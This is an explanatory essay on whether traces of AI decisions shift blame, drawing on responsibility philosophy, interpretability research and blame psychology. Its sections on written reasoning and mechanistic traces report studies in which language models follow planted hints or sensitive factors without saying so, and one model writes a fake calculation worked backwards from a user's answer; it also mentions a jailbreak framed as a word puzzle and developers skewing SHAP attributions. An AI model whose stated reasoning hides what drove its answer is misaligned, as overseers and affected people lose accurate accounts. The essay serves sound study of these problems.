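# Does Being Able to Trace an AI Decision Change Who Is Blamed for It?

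## Traces, blame and the parties involved

Banks, employers and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a treatment. Some of those decisions harm people. The systems are often opaque, meaning that the staff who use them, and in many cases the engineers who built them, cannot explain a particular output. In response, computer scientists have developed methods that let people inspect how an AI decision was made. Many people expect the resulting record, or trace, to show who is at fault when a decision turns out badly. Philosophers disagree about whether it will, partly because "at fault" can mean several things.

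Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan. The bank runs her details through a credit-scoring model bought from a software company, the model returns a low score, and a loan officer refuses the loan after spending a few minutes on the file. She would have repaid the money, and her score was low mainly because of where she lives. The philosopher Coeckelbergh (2019) gives two similar examples in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*: a man who fails to get a loan only because of his neighbourhood, and a banker who cannot explain why the AI recommends refusing credit.

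The woman is the decision subject, the person others decide about. She might blame the AI itself, the developer (the software company), the deployer (the bank), or the operator (the loan officer who worked with the score and was supposed to check it). She might also conclude that no one is to blame.

Each of the humans involved has a possible defence. The loan officer saw a number and no reason for it. The bank bought a product that had passed its tests. The developer never dealt with the applicant and may have lacked the means to find the problem. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out that developers often have no data on the characteristics, such as sexual orientation, for which they would need to test a system for bias. Coeckelbergh rules out the AI as a responsible party by assuming that a system without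 freedom or consciousness cannot bear responsibility. He says he is not defending this assumption, and ordinary people may not share it.

### Four kinds of trace

A trace is any inspectable record of how an AI system reached a decision. The research on blame and oversight deals with four kinds.

- A log records events: the data that went into the model, the version that ran, the score that came out, and what the loan officer did next.
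- A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for the output, so that the officer might see that the applicant's postcode lowered her score more than her income did.
- Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer.
- A mechanistic trace identifies the internal components and computations of the model that caused its output.

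Any of these can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't show what actually produced the decision, and some are unfaithful much more often than others.

Philosophers mostly write about "explanation" or "explainability" without specifying the kind of trace, so applying their claims to particular traces takes some interpretation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, count a system as explainable when a user can study and understand how it maps inputs mathematically to outputs. A log provides far less than that. Baum, Mantel and colleagues require only the few most relevant pieces of information on which the system in fact relied, so a faithful feature attribution might be enough for them. Logs are useful for a different purpose, which is establishing who did what and when. Coeckelbergh notes that aviation accident investigators try to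 reconstruct this, and that without such a record nobody can separate the contributions of the many people who wrote, trained, sold and maintained a piece of software.

### Cause, blame, answerability and liability

The loan officer's signature, the postcode field, and an engineer's decision, perhaps years earlier, to include that field were all causes of the refusal. Many things can be causally responsible for an outcome in this sense. Baum and colleagues observe that computer scientists call a component "responsible" for a failure when the failure depended on it, and that this implies nothing about moral responsibility. A person can likewise cause a harm without deserving criticism for it, for instance because she had no idea what she was doing. Blame is the further judgment that someone deserves criticism for her part in the harm.

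Answerability is the duty to give reasons for a decision to the people it affects. It often falls on the same person as blame, but it need not. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) separates three questions: who is to blame, whose decision it was, and who can justify it. A manager may take the blame for a decision that an employee made. A reviewer who negligently relied on an opaque system may deserve blame for doing so even if they cannot justify the result.

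Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to accept punishment. Lawmakers can impose it without requiring proof of fault, and some scholars have proposed no-fault compensation schemes for harm from AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating such schemes as a full answer, because deciding who pays does not establish who acted wrongly, and a rich company may absorb the cost.

The literature uses "accountability" inconsistently, which can mislead readers. Baum and colleagues and Zeiser use it to mean blameworthiness, whereas Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use it to mean the duty to explain oneself and call blameworthiness "culpability".

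### The responsibility gap

Philosophers since Aristotle have set two conditions for holding a person morally responsible. She must originate the action and have enough control over it (the control condition), and she must not be ignorant of what she is doing (the knowledge condition). One kind of ignorance Aristotle lists is ignorance of the instrument one is using. Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers have neglected this kind, and it describes the use of opaque software rather well.

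To be directly responsible for doing something, a person must be in a position to know that she is doing that particular thing. Baum and colleagues give the example of someone who turns on a light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes her neighbour. She knows that she is flipping a switch but is in no position to know that she is electrocuting anyone, so she is not directly responsible for the electrocution. Similarly, the loan officer knows that she is refusing an application but may have no way of knowing that she is refusing it because of an address.

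Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines make such cases systematic. For ordinary machines, he wrote, society has a workable rule that the operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. The operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by setting out what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. In a plain accident, such as when a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

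This rule does not fit a machine that keeps learning after delivery. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since installation. Matthias calls the growing class of machine actions that nobody controls enough to be fairly held responsible for the "responsibility gap".

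His argument has two parts, and a trace helps much less with the second. The first is that nobody can read a neural network. Older expert systems stored their knowledge as explicit rules that an engineer could inspect and correct. A neural network stores it in a large matrix of weights, which Matthias thought people could only probe from outside with test inputs. A mechanistic trace is an attempt to do what he thought was impossible. The second part is that nobody can predict a machine that keeps changing. Even if an engineer could reconstruct every computation in the lift a week later, they would still have had no warning of what it was about to do.

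The loan case mainly involves the first strand. A credit model need not change between one applicant and the next, so blame is hard to assign mainly because the model is opaque and many people are involved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that this "problem of many hands" predates AI, because large bureaucracies and companies have long produced harms for which no individual seems to deserve blame.

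### Explanation as a remedy

If ignorance excuses the loan officer, an explanation ought to remove the excuse. Coeckelbergh's version of this argument has two parts. The person who acts on an AI's output needs to understand it to know what she is doing. The person affected by the decision is entitled to ask why it was made, so somebody must be able to tell her. Coeckelbergh thinks the duty to explain falls on humans, and that a technically transparent system matters because it equips them to answer. The system does not have to be completely transparent, since people rarely give or expect complete causal histories when they explain things to each other.

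Baum and colleagues develop the argument with a hiring case. Herbert, a personnel manager, follows a system's recommendation to reject April, a Black woman. The recommendation results from a bias in the system, but the system is accredited and Herbert has good reason to trust it, so he is not to blame for discriminating against her. Suppose the system had also explained that its ranking depended on April's college, hobbies and postcode. Herbert may recognise a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and he should at least become suspicious and check how the system rates similar candidates. If he rejects her anyway, he can no longer plead ignorance. The same would hold for a loan officer who saw how much the postcode had counted.

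They prefer this to blaming whoever built or bought the system, because those people often have good excuses. Too many of them contributed, the particular error may have been unforeseeable, and the system may have been the least biased that anyone could build.

They add a dilemma about disagreement. Suppose Herbert had put April in his top three and the system had not. The system may have detected that candidates with her profile soon leave for better jobs, or it may be biased. Without its reasons he cannot tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. When the system's recommendation matches his own, it adds nothing. This dilemma seems a little too neat, because a reviewer could reasonably defer to a system with a good track record. They concede this in a footnote, but reply that track records are often evenly matched or hard to establish. That reply is stronger for hiring than for lending,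 where the bank eventually learns which borrowers default, though never which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

On this account, an explanation changes the reviewer's position so that going along with a bad score becomes a fault, rather than uncovering a fault that already existed. A trace can therefore make the officer blameworthy only if it is on her screen before she decides, although one first produced in court two years later may still show what the model did. The account also directs blame towards the last person in the chain, which is one reason people worry that explanations can shield developers. Baum and colleagues deny that this excuses developers, and note that a human reviewer is well placed to notice a malfunctioning system and so expose its makers' mistakes.

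A related framework, "meaningful human control", began in the debate over autonomous weapons. One of its two requirements is the tracing condition, which despite its name concerns people, not records. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci define it as requiring at least one person in the chain of design, development and use who knows enough about the system's capabilities and limits, and who understands, and is able to live up to, her role as someone others may legitimately blame. The framework leaves open how much she must know. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether she needs expert knowledge of the system's inner logic or only familiarity with its usual behaviour. He says the vagueness is deliberate, so that designers can adapt the condition to different settings. He regards explainability as a common way to meet the condition for systems that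 advise a human, and the most straightforward one.

### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that explainability is "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for dealing with responsibility gaps. Santoni de Sio repeats the claim in *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* (2024).

They argue that tracing a decision is not enough to settle who is to blame, first because of the problem of many hands: several people contribute to the outcome. Even a perfect account of the model's computation would not show who in the bank chose the product, set the cut-off and decided how many minutes an officer gets per file. They also point out that a complex system may be understandable only after the fact, slowly, and to a select group. Being able to explain a harm afterwards therefore does not mean that anyone involved could have foreseen it or had the means to prevent it.

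They offer two counterexamples to the necessity claim. In one, a military commander knowingly deploys an unpredictable system, and it kills civilians. In the other, a manager at a car company puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour. Both are to blame, and we can see this without knowing how the system works, because the fault lies in the decision to use it. A head of lending who bought a score that she knew nobody could explain would be in much the same position. The authors are less sure that this extends to developers, who tend to have less say in such decisions.

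The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since Baum and colleagues claim only that explanation to a human reviewer is one good way of securing responsibility, and often the best. In practice, they divide over whether deploying an opaque system is itself a fault. If it is, the bank is to blame and a trace adds little. If the bank acted reasonably, because the score was accredited and better than any alternative, then no one is to blame unless the reviewer could see what she was approving. The sufficiency objection looks harder to answer. An officer may have a clear explanation but no time to read it and no authority to overrule the score. Blaming her for a decision she could not control would be what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call scapegoating.

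Others would close the gap without explaining the model. Nyholm and Lang propose that the people involved with opaque AI in healthcare voluntarily take on some responsibility for things they are not strictly to blame for. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), denies that there is a gap. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a prior obligation to guard against it, whether or not she did anything wrong. A lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck still owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best. By that test, the developer's engineers, the bank and the loan officer may all be answerable to the refused applicant, and the practical problem is that too many people are responsible.

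Kiener says explicitly that answerability, in his sense, does not require a detailed account of what happened. This seems right for the lorry driver but less satisfying for the applicant, who wants to know why the bank refused her. An officer who can say only that the score was low fits Kozlovski's description of Herbert as a messenger delivering the system's verdict.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) combine the two lines of thought. They consider AI agents that carry out long series of actions on their own, such as one that handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence every hour. Checking each action would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so they want the user to set rules and limits beforehand, then review the agent's logs and justifications afterwards and tighten the rules for the next round. Under their proposal, the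 user is answerable for the results regardless of fault, and she uses the trace to write the next set of instructions rather than to inform a decision as she makes it.

These arguments all concern when blame would be fair. Whether a trace changes how people and courts actually assign blame is an empirical question, and so is whether it improves oversight by helping someone like the loan officer catch a bad score before it does harm. The two answers could easily differ. For example, a feature attribution that the officer never had time to read might not help the applicant, but could still count heavily against her in court.

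## What a trace can and cannot show

The four kinds of trace differ a good deal in what they can establish about a particular decision, and so in how much weight they deserve on an officer's screen or in a courtroom. A log is the simplest and often the most dependable, while a mechanistic trace goes deepest into the model's internal workings and is the hardest to obtain.

### Logs

If the bank's software kept proper records, the log of the refused application can show what happened, but not why the score was low. The log also makes the other kinds of trace possible, because an investigator with the exact inputs and model version can run the model again and examine it. If the bank has replaced the model and kept no copy, any later explanation will be about a different model from the one that scored the applicant.

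Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, review how AI agents built on language models fail. The failures they list include audit trails too poor for forensic review, and one example is a loan decision that nobody can audit. Agents need fuller logs than scoring models because an early mistake can affect every later step, and a record of the final action alone would not show which step went wrong.

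### Feature attributions

A feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation produced by a separate method, which varies the inputs or otherwise probes the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) groups such methods under the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" Many of these methods build on Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the change in the score.

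Take a model with a set $N$ of $n$ inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the change in the score when the model receives the applicant's real values for the inputs in $S$ and typical values for all the others. The share of input $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the score when $i$ is added to the inputs already in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly those inputs come before $i$. So the formula adds the inputs one at a time, in every order, and averages the change in the score when $i$ is added.

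Suppose the applicant's income alone lowers her score by 10 points, her postcode alone lowers it by 20, and the two together lower it by 40. If income comes first, it accounts for 10 points and postcode for the remaining 30. If postcode comes first, it accounts for 20 and income for the other 20. Averaging over the two possible orders gives income (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 points and postcode (30 + 20) / 2 = 25. The shares add up to the full 40, as Shapley values always do.

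The averaging loses some information. Together, the two inputs lower the applicant's score by 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits those 10 points equally between them. A simpler model, in which income always lowered her score by 15 points and postcode always lowered it by 25, would produce the same two shares. But with a typical postcode, her score would have been 25 points higher under the simpler model and 30 points higher under the actual one, a difference she may well want to know about. The shares also depend on what counts as "typical", since comparing her with the average approved borrower could give different numbers from comparing her with the average applicant.

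People with a stake in the result can also manipulate it. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) point out in *Interpretability as Alignment* that a developer can manipulate SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, so that it attributes a decision to harmless inputs when the decision depends on a sensitive one.

Suppose, however, that the figures are accurate and the postcode accounted for most of the lost points. The figures still do not show who chose postcode as an input. It might have been an engineer at the software company, a bank employee who asked for it, or an automatic procedure that kept whatever predicted default. Nor do they show whether the law or the bank's own policy permitted its use, or whether the loan officer could have noticed anything wrong, even if the number was on her screen. Perhaps every applicant from that part of town lost about 25 points. An officer who saw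 one such file a month would have had little reason to suspect a problem, but an analyst with access to all the files could have found the pattern in an afternoon.

### Written reasoning

A bank could instead have a language model assess the application and write out its reasoning. This kind of trace is attractive because anyone can read it, but it may leave out whatever drove the answer. Researchers usually measure such omissions by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

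Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured that answer. In another, the model had supposedly chosen it in an earlier conversation. In a third, it supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as an influence and had another language model judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

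Across 10,276 such cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and bigger models did not reliably do better. It also varied by hint, from 79.4% for the supposed unauthorised access to 53.9% for the professor and 35.5% for the model's own earlier answer.

The exact percentages may not be reliable. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose test Young adapted, reported acknowledgement rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. Classifying Young's own cases a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Still, all of these measurements showed a substantial number of omissions.

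It also matters which text the bank keeps. Reasoning models produce a long "thinking" text followed by a shorter answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the answer, and in another 11.8% it appeared in neither. A bank that stored only the answers would have no record of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. The counts are based on keywords, so they show whether the text mentioned the hint, but not whether it presented the hint as a reason for the answer.

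Many of the newer closed models show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning, so information can be lost in the summary as well as in the reasoning itself. A post on experiments run by an automated system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, covers thirty models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and their summaries rarely mentioned doing so. In all thirty models, the reasoning credited a hint less often when the hint was right than when it was wrong. Excluding questions that models solved unaided on a second attempt cut the median gap from 34 percentage points to 19.

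*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on tasks much closer to a loan file than exam questions with planted hints. Seven models decided on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, as well as on job and university applications. Another model suggested factors that might sway the decisions, and the researchers generated pairs of applications intended to differ only in one such factor. They flagged a factor if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the models' reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

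A single sentence about the applicant's religion shifted Claude Sonnet 4's decisions, and the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When a decision flipped, the model cited religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Two other models favoured applications written in a more formal tone, again mostly without citing tone.

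Arcuschin and colleagues caution that an unmentioned factor is not necessarily an improper one, and that their edits may have changed more than they intended. Their method is also better at showing how a model behaves overall than at showing what affected a single applicant. They ran each version of an application only once, and a model's answers can vary from run to run, so different decisions on one pair of versions could be due to chance, though the pattern across thousands of pairs is much harder to explain that way.

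A loan officer, however, sees only one file with one piece of reasoning. Either passage about the debt ratio would look sensible on its own, even to a reviewer who is good at noticing flawed reasoning. The text can prove that a consideration appeared in the reasoning, but not that it decided the matter or that nothing else did.

### Mechanistic traces

A mechanistic trace is an attempt to avoid this problem by examining the computation directly. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. Individual neurons work poorly as the parts because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore replace some of the network's components with a trained substitute made of "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. A circuit is a set of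 connected parts that together carry out a particular computation.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. In their introductory example, the model had to complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly gave Austin. It might have worked out that the state was Texas and then found the capital, or it might have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin.

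To find out, they built a replacement model in which 30 million features stood in for many of the original neurons. They then drew an attribution graph for this one prompt. Each node is an active feature, and each arrow represents the push that one feature gives another. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the usual formula for the strength of an arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$:

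$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the source feature is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its influence on the target. The researchers removed the nodes that contributed little and grouped the rest by meaning. The resulting graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both of the suspected routes.

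A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, which they had identified from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which memorisation alone would not explain.

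Knowing which parts produce a behaviour helps people change it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) regard this as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations. Feature attribution also involves changing something and observing the output, but it changes only the inputs, whereas the Dallas experiment changed an intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

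The same tools can sometimes expose unfaithful written reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the cosine of a large number, which it could not compute directly, and told it what answer the user had reached by hand. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to an intermediate figure that fit. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to match. The equivalent in lending would be a circuit running from the applicant's neighbourhood to the refusal while the written reasoning discussed only her debts.

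### Incomplete, expensive and not unique

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their method also does not explain what causes attention, the process that moves information from one part of a text to another. In the cosine example, they could not say why the model had used the user's answer.

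The graphs are also poor at explaining why something failed to happen, because they consist of active features. When the researchers disguised a request for bomb-making instructions as a word puzzle, the model began to comply before it refused. The graph did not show why the model had not refused sooner, so the researchers had to look for candidate features separately and test them. This gap is a particular problem for assigning blame because inquiries into harm are often about omissions, such as why a system did not flag an application with half its data missing. Researchers have since refined these methods, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still consider it unclear, in their broad survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the serious failures that other tests handle badly.

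Tracing also requires a lot of computation. According to *ADAG* (2026), intervening on a model's components takes so much that researchers often use less demanding mathematical approximations to find circuits. *CodeCircuit* (2026) traced a model with 2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Even so, its experiments kept at most 8,192 features per graph and skipped every prompt longer than 550 characters. That is about the length of a short paragraph, and a loan file with bank statements and correspondence is far longer.

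Long outputs are even harder to trace. Lindsey and colleagues typically traced one output token, a word or part of a word, at a time. In Young's tests, the models' median reasoning lengths ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. Tracing all of it could take thousands of graphs, so in practice an investigator has to choose which tokens to examine, and a different choice might give a different impression. People also have to interpret the graphs, although *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a way to make labelling groups of features less laborious. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues use a model to describe internal activity in ordinary language. These descriptions are much easier to read, but someone also has to check that they are faithful.

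The most troubling limit, at least in principle, is that several explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had on average 535.8 valid interpretations, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another. Tests based on intervention did not single out one explanation either. Two different algorithms for computing XOR both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different mappings onto the network.

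Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks differ drastically from large language models and that the problem may not carry over. Training a network on several tasks at once did reduce the number of explanations. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

Williams and colleagues question whether there should be a single correct breakdown of a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and the useful level depends on the purpose. This seems a good answer for an engineer who wants to fix a model, but it is less helpful in a dispute over blame. Two valid circuits could both run from the postcode to the refusal and differ in ways that don't matter to the applicant. But if the postcode serves as a proxy for house prices in one and for ethnicity in the other, the bank's expert and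 the applicant's expert could each present a circuit that passes the tests.

A circuit may also be valid for a task in general but wrong for a particular case. Researchers commonly look for one circuit per task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found from different variants of the same task can share few connections, and that one variant's circuit may reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another. An auditor who finds a circuit by studying a thousand refusals might therefore not have found the one that produced a particular applicant's refusal.

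### From the computation to the people

Better tools may remove some of these limits. Even then, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's objection implies, knowing what computed the low score would not settle who should have prevented it. Two banks could use the same model and refuse the same applicant, with identical traces. At the first bank, a test had shown that the model gave low scores to creditworthy people from the applicant's district, and a manager approved the model anyway. At the second, the staff had run a sensible set of tests and found nothing. The manager at the first bank looks blameworthy and the staff at the second may not be, but the traces would not show this difference.

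What distinguishes them is evidence about what people knew, when they knew it and what they could have done. Four sorts of record would supply much of it:

- design records, showing who proposed postcode as an input, for what reason, and what alternatives they considered;
- test results, including which groups of applicants the tests covered, what they found and who received the report;
- approvals, with the names of those who bought the model, set the cut-off score and allowed its use for this type of loan, and the information they had at the time;
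- a record of what the loan officer saw, meaning the screen as it appeared that day, with any explanation or warning on it, along with the time she had and her authority to overrule the score.

Syed and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents. They divide the life of a system into six phases (specification, design, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring) and set out the evidence each should produce, with a decision point at which the project can stop. They acknowledge that the framework has no empirical validation yet. Sengupta and colleagues propose tamper-proof logs that link each decision to the circuits in the model behind it. They concede that the necessary tools, training and institutions do not exist at scale, and they warn of "explanation theater", in which a persuasive account fails under scrutiny.

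The people and companies that might later face blame would produce most of these records, so they have a reason to test narrowly or write little down. A manager may sign an approval form without ever reading the test report. The record of the officer's screen is probably the hardest to slant, because software can capture it automatically, but it cannot show whether she read or understood what was there.

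## How people assign blame, and how mechanistic explanations affect it

Ordinary people, like philosophers, tend to care about what those involved in a harm knew and could have done. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) sets out the "Path Model of Blame", a psychological account of what information people look for before they blame someone and the order in which they usually look for it.

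They distinguish blame from two similar judgments. People can call an event bad, or an action wrong, without judging anyone in particular, but blame always targets a person or group. Blame also needs "warrant", meaning grounds that the accuser can offer when asked. Someone can say that stealing is just wrong without giving a reason, but someone who says that a colleague deserves blame and can't say why is breaking a social rule. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later account of the model, communities set standards of evidence for blame because it can harm the accuser and the community as well as the accused. A trace might therefore change what people privately think of the loan officer and also give them grounds to offer when they accuse her.

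### The Path Model, step by step

People begin to assign blame when they notice an event that violates a norm and decide that an agent caused it. They then judge whether the agent acted intentionally. If she did, they consider her reasons, and blame her less if the reasons justify what she did and more if the reasons are selfish or vengeful. If she did not, they blame her for the harm only if they believe, or take for granted, that she had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so.

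In the loan case, a trace could affect blame from the start. Refusing a loan doesn't in itself violate a norm, and the applicant might assume that the bank had a sensible financial reason. If a feature attribution shows that most of her lost points came from her postcode, the same refusal may look like discrimination. People then have a reason to blame someone, although the trace hasn't yet shifted blame toward any particular party. Written reasoning that discusses only her debts could instead make an improper refusal look routine.

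Apart from the log, traces show little about which humans caused the refusal. But Malle and colleagues think that even a modest causal contribution is enough to make people ask about intentions, so people would probably ask about the intentions of the developer, the bank and the officer. They might not ask about the AI's, because an agent is eligible for blame only if the violated norm applies to it and it can understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour to them. People excuse infants, and some people with serious illnesses, on these grounds.

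Intention is harder to infer from a trace. Malle and colleagues describe the adult concept of intentional action as having five components: desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness. An engineer who included postcodes to keep out the residents of one district would have all five, but one who let an automatic procedure choose the inputs would not. A heavy weight on postcode might make people suspect a deliberate choice, but they would need the design records to confirm it.

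When people consider the reasons for a decision, a language model's written reasoning can confuse them because it reads like someone's explanation of their decision. If the model writes that an applicant's debts were too high, people may accept this as a justification and blame the bank less. If the text is unfaithful, the bank has then avoided some blame because of a reason that played no part in the decision.

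Obligation depends mostly on a person's role, so a trace should affect it least. Malle and colleagues cite Hamilton's finding that people higher in a hierarchy have stronger obligations to prevent bad outcomes and receive more blame for them. They concede that there is little direct evidence on obligation, because most experiments use stories in which the agent obviously had a duty. They also note that knowing about a risk can create a duty to take special care. A head of lending who received a report on the postcode effect would have such a duty, even if she had none before.

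A trace probably most influences judgments of capacity, meaning whether someone could have foreseen the harm and could in practice have prevented it. A feature attribution on the officer's screen makes the harm easier to foresee but no easier to prevent, so the model predicts that people would blame her more mainly when they think she had the time and authority to act on it. For the developer, the relevant trace is one its engineers could have produced before it sold the system. If they had a tool that would have revealed the postcode effect and never ran it, people are likely to see the harm as preventable.

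A trace produced only after the harm might still affect how people judge the officer. Malle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to how wearing seat belts would have helped. An investigator's diagram with a thick arrow from "postcode" to "refuse" makes it easy to imagine somebody catching the error. People may then blame the officer for missing something that was never visible to her.

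### Evidence for the model

Malle and colleagues summarise two kinds of experiment on the order in which people ask questions about bad events. In one, participants read short descriptions of the events and could ask anything they liked. In the other, they accepted or declined offers of particular kinds of information. Participants who knew only that something bad had happened mostly wanted to know who or what had caused it. Those who knew that a person had caused it wanted to know whether it was intentional, and those who knew it was intentional wanted the person's reasons. The same pattern appeared when participants had only two seconds to respond to each offer. The results were less clear for unintended events. People often asked about prevention, but they also asked about background details and who else was involved.

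Another set of experiments tested how people revise their judgments of blame. Participants read, for example, that Eric had broken Monica's arm, which most people assume was an accident, and judged how much he was to blame. Some then learned Eric's reason for doing it on purpose, while others learned whether he could have prevented it. Those who had to switch from seeing an accident to seeing a deliberate act took longer to revise their judgments. People might have to make the same kind of switch when a trace makes an AI's apparent malfunction look like a choice.

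This evidence comes largely from Malle and colleagues' own laboratory, and it concerns fairly simple harms with one obvious suspect. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to their paper, Spellman argues that blame and causal judgment may influence each other repeatedly. Malle and colleagues allow that people sometimes assume answers in advance, for instance that a rival group always means harm. An applicant who distrusts banks may therefore read an ambiguous trace as proof of what she already believed. This seems a serious possibility for mechanistic traces, which take a good deal of interpretation even when nobody has a grievance.

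### Perceived mind and autonomy

Coeckelbergh assumed that an AI cannot bear responsibility, and ordinary people mostly agree. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, gave 180 people scenarios based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labelled African Americans as gorillas and an algorithm that favoured high-status staff when allocating vaccines. Participants divided responsibility among four parties, assigning on average about 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI.

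Participants who perceived more of a mind in the AI, such as an ability to plan or to feel emotions, assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to the company. The shares of the programmer and the government did not fall significantly. These results are correlations, and because the shares had to total 100%, any increase for the AI had to come from somebody else's share. Joo measured responsibility, a word that Malle and colleagues avoid because researchers have used it to mean causation, obligation, intention and blame. Joo then manipulated perceived mind directly, in one experiment by describing the AI as a tall 30-year-old man called Tay who liked hiking and owned a dog, and found that perceived mind increased blame of the AI.

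Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), varied a robot's mental abilities, which are closer to what a trace might contain. They told 347 people about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser despite being aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser will pollute the groundwater. The simplest version of Jarvis had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. A more sophisticated version had those concepts too, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most sophisticated version also had something resembling emotions.

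Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and adding emotions made no significant difference. They also thought the simplest robot was less aware of the danger, even though the story gave all three the same 20% estimate. But they judged the robot's action about equally wrong in every version. In terms of the Path Model, they recognised a wrong but did not see the simplest robot as an agent that could be to blame for it.

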